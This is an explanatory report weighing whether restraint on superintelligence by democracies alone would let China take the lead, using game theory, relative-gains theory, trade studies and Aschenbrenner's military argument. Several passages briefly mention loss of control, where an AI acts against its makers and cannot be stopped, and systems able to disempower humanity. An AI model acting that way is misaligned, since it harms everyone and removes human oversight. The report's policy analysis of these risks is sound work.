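# Would Restraint on Superintelligence by Democracies Alone Hand the Lead to Rivals?

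## The argument and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but many leading AI companies say they aim to build it, and since 2025 tens of thousands of people have signed a call to prohibit it. Some opponents want a taboo as well as a law. A taboo here is a shared belief that building such a system is wrong in itself, so that states rule it out without weighing it case by case, much as most governments now do with poison gas.

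A common objection to the taboo on superintelligence is that democracies would honour it while China or another rival would carry on and gain a lasting advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes an author from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The argument has five premises, and each rests on different evidence.

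| | Premise | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence would give great power to whoever holds it first. | The case that no state can win a race to superintelligence |
| 2 | Democracies would keep a taboo on building it. | The case for restraint that depends on what rivals do |
| 3 | At least one rival able to build it would not keep the taboo. | Whether China would hold back and how much time a lead allows |
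| 4 | That rival would therefore take the lead. | Whether China would hold back and how much time a lead allows; both sections on past cases |
| 5 | Being led by that rival is worse than the risks of going on. | Relative gains in international relations theory; Weighing a lead against the risk of losing control |

The argument's conclusion is that democracies should not adopt the taboo. This does not depend on superintelligence being safe. A person can think it dangerous to everyone and still believe that stopping alone would be a mistake, so reassurances and warnings about the technology both tend to miss the point in dispute.

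The "therefore" in premise 4 depends on two assumptions. If democracies stop and a rival goes on, the rival takes the lead only if it has the chips and researchers to do so on its own and does so before the democracies notice and start again.

Strategists call the power in premise 1 a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. They disagree about whether superintelligence would confer one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might lower the risk of a preventive war over AI, cites a finding by the researcher Coates that, for technical reasons, sole possession of powerful AI would probably not give a state such dominance.

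The main risk in premise 5 is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Roussel and colleagues treat this as a public cost because it falls on the developer and the rival alike. Winning the race is therefore worth less than it looks, since a state that races endangers itself as well as its rival. But a state that holds back alone is still exposed to its rival's accidents, so it gains less safety than it would if both held back.

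### What a taboo would forbid

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the clearest text on what people want to rule out. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In the statement's single operative sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it.

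At least 71,390 people have signed the call for a prohibition. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, matter more for the objection, because both spent years on rivalry between states and still signed. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. This gives premise 2 some support, since a democratic government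 would find it easier to keep a ban that most voters want, though the respondents did not have to make the large sacrifices a ban might require.

The prohibition covers developing superintelligence, which is broader than a ban on using it, but it leaves most AI alone. The institute wants companies to keep building controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads the sentence as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. On that reading, the ban would apply to a few very large projects.

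The point at which restraint would begin depends on how superintelligence is defined, and definitions differ. The Statement's preamble describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's release has "most" in place of "essentially all". The American legislators Sanders and Casar set a much lower threshold. Their proposed bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A threshold at human level would take effect months or years before the Statement's, depending on how fast the technology moves, and the objection would apply that much earlier.

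Read strictly, the Statement describes a ban that can be lifted, which is weaker than a taboo. Its signatories disagree about which they want. Russell said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, which is the language of taboo. The objection depends on what other states do, but neither condition for lifting the ban concerns that. A country that wrote the Statement into its own law and followed it exactly would have to keep holding back even while a rival built superintelligence.

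### "Super Intelligence" in American official documents

Recent US government papers use the word "superintelligence" in a different sense. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, reports and websites. The order takes its definition from the existing statute on AI, so the new term covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), statutes and earlier regulations keep the old term for now, and the president's science adviser must propose a new legal definition.

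Usage is mixed for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State and Energy Department pages, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

The double meaning matters most in diplomacy. After a summit in September 2026, the White House said that the United States and China had agreed to use the new term and to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Those talks cover the risks and benefits of AI in general, and neither government has agreed in them to forgo superintelligence in the older sense. From here on, this report uses the word only in that older sense, except in quotations and official names.

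### Halts, slowdowns and bans on one kind of system

Proposals for restraint come in three forms, and the objection does not bear on them equally.

A halt stops all work at the frontier for a time. In a 2023 open letter, researchers and executives asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Whether a halt by the democracies alone would give rivals the lead depends on how long it lasts compared with the size of the democracies' lead. If they were nine months ahead, to take a hypothetical figure, a six-month halt would leave them three months ahead, and a one-year halt would leave them three months behind.

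A slowdown lets work continue at a lower speed. Team Human calls for a global slowdown through international agreements in *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge that popular video creators are promoting. Some company heads also want a slowdown. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin explains that they speak of "pacing" AI and avoid the word "pause" because many in the industry think that anything that can be invented eventually will be. They therefore consider an indefinite stop impractical and hope to slow development enough to get safeguards in place. Working at half speed for a year gives up six months of lead, the same as a six-month halt, but a government can adjust a slowdown as it learns how close the rival is.

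The Statement's signatories ask for a ban on one kind of system. The objection is weakest against such a ban while everyone is far from the threshold, because a country then gives up nothing by complying and can still compete in ordinary AI, including in weapons, industry and medicine. The objection is strongest near the threshold. If premise 1 is right, most of the prize then comes from the banned systems, and because the ban has no end date, a rival that ignores it has as long as it needs to build them. Sanders and Casar combine two of the forms, with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a federal regulator has rules in place. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reported that in December 2026 Sanders was still urging Congress to pass both.

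A ban on one kind of system also raises the problem of breakout, a sudden return to forbidden work by a party that has kept the means to resume it. A country with large data centres and models just below the banned level has kept nearly all of those means. Any agreement would then depend on verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping their word. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as key issues whether such an agreement could be verified and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring. It also raises the longer-term worry that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, where inspectors would have far more to watch.

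### Restraint alone and restraint on conditions

Unilateral restraint means holding back regardless of what rivals do, with no promise from them in return. Conditional restraint means holding back only if, or only as long as, rivals verifiably do the same. The objection, as usually stated, is to unilateral restraint, and much of the disagreement arises because one side attacks unilateral restraint while the other defends conditional restraint.

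Most prominent calls for restraint are conditional. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", words that appear in a draft bill from the Senate Legislative Counsel (2026). The heads of two leading AI companies have set similar conditions. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. Amodei develops the idea in his 2026 essays.

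Other proposals would have one democracy move first. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, urges Britain to prohibit superintelligence and take the lead internationally. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek agreements to prevent it everywhere else, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Supporters hope that other countries will follow, but until they do, the restraint is unilateral and the objection applies in full.

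*Demonstrating Restraint* uses "restraint" in another sense, to mean a strategy for reassuring adversaries who fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to trample them. The paper lists not building superintelligence at all as a separate option.

### The race as a game

In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, the argument can be reduced to two players, the democracies and a rival, who each either race or hold back. The table shows how each player ranks the four possible outcomes in two different games, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the democracies' ranking first and the rival's second.

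| Democracies | Rival | Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | Nobody builds superintelligence | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Race | Hold back | The democracies lead | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Hold back | Race | The rival leads | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Race | Race | Both race, with little time for safety | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, racing gives the democracies 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing gives them 2 instead of 1, the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

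The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The game differs by a single change to the ranking, with the players now preferring joint restraint to leading alone, perhaps because leading alone still carries a risk of losing control. Each player then wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so both joint restraint and a race are stable once reached.

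In a stag hunt, whether a player should hold back depends on how much it trusts the other to do the same. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = ½, so the democracies should hold back if they think the rival is more likely than not to do so. If the sucker's payoff is −5 instead of 1, the break-even point rises to 7/8. Verification helps by making a rival's restraint more certain and by catching cheating early enough to make the sucker's payoff less bad.

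A side that stops alone while its rival races gets the sucker's payoff in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so the objection to unilateral restraint holds in both. The objection has force against conditional restraint only in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side would cheat even if it were sure the other was honest. People often use the name of one game while describing the other. Martin writes that the American AI companies see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which none will slow down without assurance that the others would not exploit it. But players in a true prisoner's dilemma would race even with that assurance, so if assurance would be enough to make the companies slow down, they are in a stag hunt.

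In the table, premise 5 also amounts to the claim that the sucker's payoff is lower than the payoff from a race by both sides. Swapping those two numbers in the stag hunt, so that holding back while the rival races is worth 2 and a race by both is worth 1, makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. Someone who believes that a second racer makes catastrophe much more likely, and that life under a rival's lead would be bearable, should rank the two payoffs this way.

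Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model of the same choice, with one state ahead of the other and a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. They found four possible situations. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause out of self-interest. In "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is a race. "Trust" corresponds to the stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and the laggard takes the chance to overtake it. This is close to what the objectors predict, except that the leader is still acting in its own interest. Which situation the states are in depends mainly on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues, two of whose seven members are affiliated with the institute behind the Statement, argue that a moratorium can be rational but concede that the scope for one currently looks limited.

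Tables like this one leave out how each side interprets the other's intentions. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. American officials may regard a large AI programme as insurance against China, while Chinese officials may see it as a bid for dominance and speed up their own. Both governments can then end up racing even if both would prefer mutual restraint.

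The numbers also depend on what a state counts as a gain. Suppose an agreement is worth 5 to the democracies and 8 to China. Compared with having no agreement, the democracies gain 5, which is their absolute gain. In relative gains, which compare what each side gets, they are 3 behind China. A government that considers only its absolute gain will sign, but one that fears what China could do with the extra 3 may refuse. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this fear in a formula.

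## Relative gains in international relations theory

Grieco's formula gives the value of an outcome to a state, *U*, as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. A state with a *k* of 0 considers only its own payoff. The agreement worth 5 to the democracies and 8 to China has a gap of 3, so the democracies value it at 5 − 3*k*. If having no agreement is worth 0 to both sides, the democracies sign when *k* is below 5/3 and refuse when it is above.

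The formula appears in Grieco (1988), *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, a critique of the liberal institutionalists. They argued that states can cooperate without a world government if international institutions help them keep their promises. They treated cheating as the main obstacle, which in Grieco's terms amounts to assuming that *k* is 0. Grieco thought *k* was always above 0, so a state might turn down even a cheat-proof agreement because its partner would gain more from it.

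A treaty to halt work on superintelligence could fail because each side fears the other will cheat. Even if inspectors settled that fear, the treaty could still fail over which side lost more by stopping. A halt would require the leading country to give up its lead and the other to give up its hope of catching up.

### Why a state would care what its rival gets

Grieco was defending realism, the school that explains world politics by competition for power and security. Its modern form starts from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, another leading realist, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions: states are the main actors in a system of anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them, and they want to survive above all else.

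The concern with relative gains arises because a state that nobody will rescue has to rely on its own strength, which matters only in comparison with the strength of others. An army that is ample against one neighbour may be hopeless against another. A state therefore has to consider how its partner will use its gains from any bargain. In Waltz's example, two states divide a gain two to one, and the state with the larger share spends it on a policy meant to damage or destroy the other. Waltz concluded that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?", where secure states could ask whether both will gain. Trusting the other country's present government does not remove this concern. As Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a partner that is content today may have new rulers or new ambitions in ten years.

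In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz described power as a means and held that states run risks if they have too little or too much of it. A weak state invites attack, and a very strong one frightens others into arming and allying against it. On this view, a democracy has good reason not to fall behind China in AI, but also reason to hesitate before openly seeking a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals who see it coming may act before it arrives.

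Mearsheimer is less cautious, arguing in a version of realism called offensive realism that a state can never be sure of others' intentions, so it is safest when it is far stronger than they are. In a 1994 article, he named relative gains and cheating as the two main obstacles to cooperation. He argued that cheating is especially dangerous in military matters because new weapons can shift the balance of power quickly, so a state that cheats may be able to defeat its victim decisively before the victim can respond. The objection to the taboo on superintelligence applies this argument to a new technology.

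Keohane and Martin (1995) replied for the institutionalists that the debate over relative gains was muddled. They argued that if states do worry about who gains more, institutions become more useful, because they can show each member what the others are getting and help even out the shares. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, disputes the theory's assumption that states treat survival as an absolute goal. Resources are scarce, and governments accept some risk to national survival in return for other things, or they would spend everything they had on defence. In the formula, this means that *k* may be large but has a limit, and a big enough absolute loss can outweigh any gap.

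### How concern for the gap changes a stag hunt

The formula matters most for deciding whether the situation is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because the objection has force against conditional restraint only in a prisoner's dilemma. In one example of a stag hunt, each side gets 4 if both show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other side races. These numbers are amounts, unlike the ranks in the earlier table of four outcomes.

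When both sides hold back or both race, their payoffs are equal, so the gap is zero and *k* has no effect. When only one side races, its *V* is 3 and its *W* is 0, which gives 3 − *k*(0 − 3), or 3 + 3*k*. For the side that holds back, *V* is 0 and *W* is 3, which gives −3*k*.

| *k* | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed to justify holding back |
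|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 2 | −0.6 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 4 | 2 | −0.9 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | −1.5 | Racing always pays more |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −3 | Racing always pays more |

Once *k* exceeds 1/3, racing alone is worth more than joint restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This happens because the two governments care more about the gap between their payoffs, even though the material payoffs themselves have not changed.

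Concern for the gap makes restraint harder well before that point. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* − 3*k*(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth (3 + 3*k*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 2/3 + *k*. A government with no concern for the gap therefore needs to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back, and one with a *k* of 0.3 needs to be 97% confident. Good verification might provide that much confidence. If *k* is above 1/3, a government would do better by racing even if it were certain that the rival had stopped, so an agreement would need penalties large enough to make racing alone unattractive.

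The threshold of 1/3 depends on these particular payoffs. In general, the game changes when *k* exceeds the amount by which joint restraint beats racing alone, divided by the size of the lead from racing alone. Here that is (4 − 3)/(3 − 0). If joint restraint were worth 10, *k* would have to exceed 7/3. A danger to both sides also raises the threshold, because it makes racing less valuable without changing the lead. If any race lowered each side's payoff by a further 2, racing alone would be worth 1 + 3*k*, and *k* would have to exceed 1.

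The formula offers no way to measure *k*, so the example is no basis for predicting what Washington or Beijing will do. But it shows that two people can agree about every material consequence of a race and still disagree about which game the states are playing.

### The cost of being exploited

Ten years before Grieco, Jervis asked what makes cooperation under anarchy more or less likely. He argued that the fear of being exploited, and so receiving the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating when others do not, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A starving hunter will leave the stag to chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he will die if they let him down, while a well-fed hunter can take the risk because he would survive.

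A state that can tolerate the sucker's payoff, meaning it can survive being cheated, also doesn't have to decide at the same time as its rival. It can wait until the rival's choice is clear and then respond. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, so it could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent and wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before stopping it. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to small threats and interfered in its neighbours' affairs.

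Americans had the same disagreement over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Both camps wanted the United States to be secure, but they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Premise 5 of the objection raises the same issue for superintelligence. Jervis adds that the worst result of being exploited is the loss of sovereignty, which states fear more when the likely winner has a very different ideology. A democracy would therefore worry more about a lead held by China's one-party state than by another democracy.

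Jervis thought cooperation was easiest when being exploited does little harm and a breakdown of cooperation does a lot. But if a breakdown is so harmful that a race by both sides becomes the worst outcome for each, while each would still most like to race alone, the prisoner's dilemma turns into the game of Chicken. A player who expects the other to race then does better by holding back, so each tries to convince the other that it will race whatever happens. Greater danger therefore does not automatically lead to restraint, and it can give an advantage to the government that seems more reckless.

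One of Jervis's examples shows how a government can rule out restraint by not considering it. In 1903, a British army memorandum examined whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared the cases in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, and both built, and it recommended building. The author never mentioned the fourth case, in which neither country built and both saved their money. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis. An argument that compares only an American lead with a Chinese lead similarly omits the case in which both countries hold back.

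The threat that governments perceive also matters, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. Between the wars, France saw Germany as a greater danger than Britain did and kept a larger army, which may have fed the hostility it feared. The British took Hitler for an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. Jervis concludes that British policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but instead "helped destroy Europe". The theory of the security dilemma is therefore not a general argument for trusting a rival.

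Jervis argues that inspection helps states cooperate, although even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a state will want later. Dividing a large bargain into small steps also helps, because neither side can lose much in any one step.

### When the gap should not matter

The political scientist Duncan Snidal accepted that states might seek relative gains but thought realists had misjudged the consequences. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), he shows that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but that the effect is much smaller when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma and shrinks further as the number of competitors grows.

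Whether an unequal agreement leaves a state behind depends on how many other states there are. Suppose a state compares its own gain with the average gain of all other states, and an agreement gives it 5 and its partner 8. If there are only two states, signing leaves it 3 behind. If there is also one bystander that gets nothing, the average gain of the others is 4, and the state is 1 ahead. With four such bystanders, the average is 1.6 and the state is 3.4 ahead. When there are many states, one that refuses every unequal agreement therefore falls behind those that accept them. Grieco disputed some of Snidal's assumptions in a 1993 exchange, and Snidal replied with a further proof that the result did not depend on them.

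Snidal's result is less reassuring in the contest over superintelligence, for two reasons. First, American and Chinese developers build nearly all of the most capable models, and an American government that fears China in particular will not feel safer because it has gained on Brazil. Snidal allowed for this case, writing that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states are central. Second, while outsiders to a trade deal miss out on the members' gains, an outsider to a superintelligence ban with enough chips and talent could gain on all the members by continuing development. More competitors might therefore make an agreement harder to keep.

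Robert Powell attributed states' concern for relative gains to the cost of using force rather than to their preferences. His *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models states that care only about their own absolute gains but may later be able to use force against each other. Suppose a rival could use its extra 3 from the agreement to seize something worth 6 from the democracies. If attacking would cost the rival 2, it will attack, and the democracies will end up with 5 − 6 = −1, so they should refuse the agreement. If attacking would cost the rival 10, it will not attack, and the democracies can sign and keep their 5. In both cases the democracies want the largest total for themselves, and only the cost of force differs.

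This means *k* depends on circumstances, which weakens the argument from anarchy. The course notes *Chapter 5 Institutions (Week 5)* point out that the cost of war can change while the international system remains equally anarchic, so anarchy alone cannot explain when states cooperate. Powell (1996) later argued that the risk of war depends on the mismatch between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. When the mismatch is small, a state would gain too little from fighting to justify the cost. If superintelligence suddenly shifted power while borders and trade rules stayed the same, the mismatch could become large.

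Powell's reasoning also limits the common reply that states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and so can reward cooperation over time. In an example from Miller (2024), *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, each player loses 15 in total over three rounds of mutual defection but only 3 over three rounds of cooperation. Drawing on Powell, Miller notes that this comparison assumes the game stays the same from round to round. A state that won a decisive strategic advantage in the first round could change the rules of the second or refuse to play it.

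*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) extends Powell's reasoning. In its model, trade makes both countries richer but can also shift power between them, which tempts the country losing ground to start a preventive trade war. Some trade barriers can keep the peace by reducing what either side would gain from such a war, though both countries give up part of their absolute gains. Applied to AI, the model implies that limits that slow a shift in power would be better than limits that speed one up, and restraint by the leader alone would speed up a shift towards the laggard.

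In *Realists as Optimists*, an article from the winter of 1994–95, the realist Charles Glaser argued that realism can recommend restraint. He reasoned that a state that depends on itself for security should choose the least dangerous policy. If it cooperates, the other side may cheat, but if it competes, it may lose an arms race or frighten an adversary into acting more aggressively. When competing is more dangerous, even a selfish and frightened state should cooperate. An adversary can also learn something about the state's motives from its restraint, because a government bent on conquest would be less willing to give up useful weapons.

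Glaser also distinguishes security from power. Two states can both become more secure if each finds it harder to attack the other, and an adversary that feels safer may be less dangerous. The important gap between states is in their ability to attack and defend, and a larger economy or a better AI model is only one part of that ability. In a 2012 article, Glaser calls it "a grave mistake" to consider power alone. Oceans make a state harder to attack, and nuclear weapons let it deter a much richer adversary. The United States and China are separated by an ocean, and both have nuclear weapons. A Chinese lead in AI would therefore endanger the United States less than a neighbour's equal lead would endanger a small country without nuclear weapons, unless superintelligence could defeat those defences.

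Mearsheimer complained in *Security Studies* that Glaser's theory is normative, meaning that it sets out how states should behave rather than explaining how they do. The complaint has less force for premise 5, which concerns what democracies ought to do, but it is serious for premise 3, which predicts what a rival will do. Glaser can show that a rational China would hold back under certain conditions without showing that the actual Chinese government would.

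### Tests on governments and voters

Most of the evidence comes from trade. In a 1990 book, Grieco tested the theory on the agreements on non-tariff barriers that the United States and the European Community reached in the Tokyo Round of trade talks. Grieco found that worries about unequal gains explained the agreements' uneven success better than fear of cheating did. This was a demanding case for the theory because the two sides were military allies.

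Michael Mastanduno tested it on American policy towards Japan, also an ally, in *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991). Japan's economy was then catching up with America's in several advanced industries. Mastanduno compared three disputes from the late 1980s, over a jointly developed fighter aircraft called the FSX, commercial satellites and high-definition television. Officials and members of Congress worried about Japan's relative gains in all three. The government acted in two, renegotiating the fighter deal to limit the technology Japan would receive and pressing Japan to open its satellite market. In the third, the White House declined to fund an American programme for high-definition television. Mastanduno used domestic politics to explain why worry about relative gains did not always lead to action, including officials' belief in free markets and which parts of the government were in charge.

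Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield looked for the effect over a longer period in a 1993 article on trade between the major powers over eight decades from 1905. They reasoned that trade makes both partners richer and so frees resources for their armies, which helps a country if its partner is an ally and endangers it if the partner is an enemy. They found that countries traded more with allies than with adversaries, and that this difference was larger when two great powers dominated the system. Both findings are consistent with the arguments of Powell and Snidal as well as Grieco, because they tie the concern about relative gains to military danger and to small numbers of states. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, report that when relations between two countries worsen, the countries adjust their trade to gain more power over each other in anticipation of future disputes.

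Survey experiments have studied the views of ordinary voters, which bear on premise 2. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,170 Americans in October 2013 and surveyed 2,350 of them again two months later. They described a trade policy and randomly varied whether the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the partner gained jobs and the United States lost them, or both countries gained.

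Support was 69% higher when the United States gained than when it lost. When the United States gained, whether the partner gained or lost made no difference on average. Support was 2.78 on a four-point scale in one version and 2.74 in the other, a difference well within chance. That is close to what the institutionalists would expect. But the average combined two groups that reacted in opposite ways. Respondents who scored below the median on "social dominance orientation", a measure of how far people value hierarchy over equality, preferred the policy that helped both countries. Those above the median preferred the policy that hurt the partner, as did the half of the sample who had earlier said that trade helps employment in other countries and hurts it in America.

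This result is hard to interpret because Mutz and Kim compared a partner that gained with a partner that lost. Some respondents may have liked the relative advantage while others disliked causing harm, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) separated them with a survey of 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some respondents read that removing import limits would benefit both countries. Telling them that the Chinese would gain significantly more than Americans lowered support by 0.71 on a seven-point scale. The drop was only 0.29 when the partner was an unnamed "Country X", and that difference could have been chance.

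Other respondents read about imposing limits that would help Americans and hurt the other country. Their support fell when they learned that the foreign losses would exceed the American gains, by 0.57 when the other country was China and by 0.80 when it was Country X. It should have risen if voters simply wanted the widest possible lead. Respondents minded falling behind China but did not want to harm it to get ahead, and many explained in their written answers that they did not want to make people suffer.

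An earlier experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro, which Yeung and Quek describe, also suggests that the partner's identity matters. Americans favoured trade restrictions most when their country was losing ground to a partner that was both wealthy and an enemy. In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (2022), Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger ran parallel surveys in China and the United States and linked the tension between the two countries to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains.

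These studies suggest that concern for relative gains varies with the rival and the person, which contradicts both a *k* of 0 and a *k* that is high for everyone. None of them examined a technology that might decide a war or escape its makers' control, and reactions to effects on jobs are a poor guide to how people would react to either. The concern might be stronger for superintelligence because more is at stake, or weaker because voters who dislike gaining a lead through others' losses may also dislike a race that endangers everyone.

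### Conditions under which relative gains should dominate

Grieco expected *k* to vary. He thought a state would care more about the gap when its partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security rather than prosperity, when its own relative power is declining, and when a gain on one issue is easy to turn into power on others. His critics give partly different conditions. The table compares both sets with the rivalry over superintelligence.

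| Relative gains should dominate when | Theorist | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is an adversary and the issue is security | Grieco | Both hold to a large degree |
| Very few states count | Snidal | Two countries lead, though others could matter if the hardware needed became cheap |
| The holder of a lead can turn it into force at an acceptable cost | Powell | In dispute, and the answer depends on what superintelligence could do |
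| A state that is exploited cannot recover in time | Jervis | In dispute, and the answer depends on how fast a lead would grow |
| Attack is easier than defence | Glaser | Distance and nuclear weapons favour defence at present |

Powell's condition matters most because the others depend on it. An adversary's larger share of the gains is frightening only if the adversary can use it against others. If a lead in AI brought wealth and prestige but no usable means of coercion, the democracies would have little reason to refuse an unequal agreement, even with a single long-standing rival. But they would have reason to refuse even a generous agreement if the lead let the rival disarm them with little loss to itself.

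## The case that restraint by democracies alone hands China the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a country with superintelligence could disarm even a nuclear power without heavy casualties. If that is right, Powell's condition holds and it would be too dangerous for the democracies to come second. His essay series, *Situational Awareness* (2024), sets out the case in detail, mostly in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail".

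### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work of human experts, and then use it to improve AI. He calls the resulting burst of progress an intelligence explosion. Whoever controlled the resulting AI would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working on weapons day and night. He estimates that they could make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

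He then uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a lead in military technology matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better night sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

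Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. That claim depends heavily on his estimate of how fast progress would be. If progress runs ten times faster than normal, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. At three times the normal pace, it equals only six to nine years. The comparison also assumes that new designs quickly become working weapons, whereas the coalition had spent years manufacturing its weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up manufacturing too, though he concedes that "frictions" could slow things down.

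Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Whether Glaser's point about nuclear deterrence holds depends on this step of the argument, which is also the most speculative because it relies on weapons that nobody has built.

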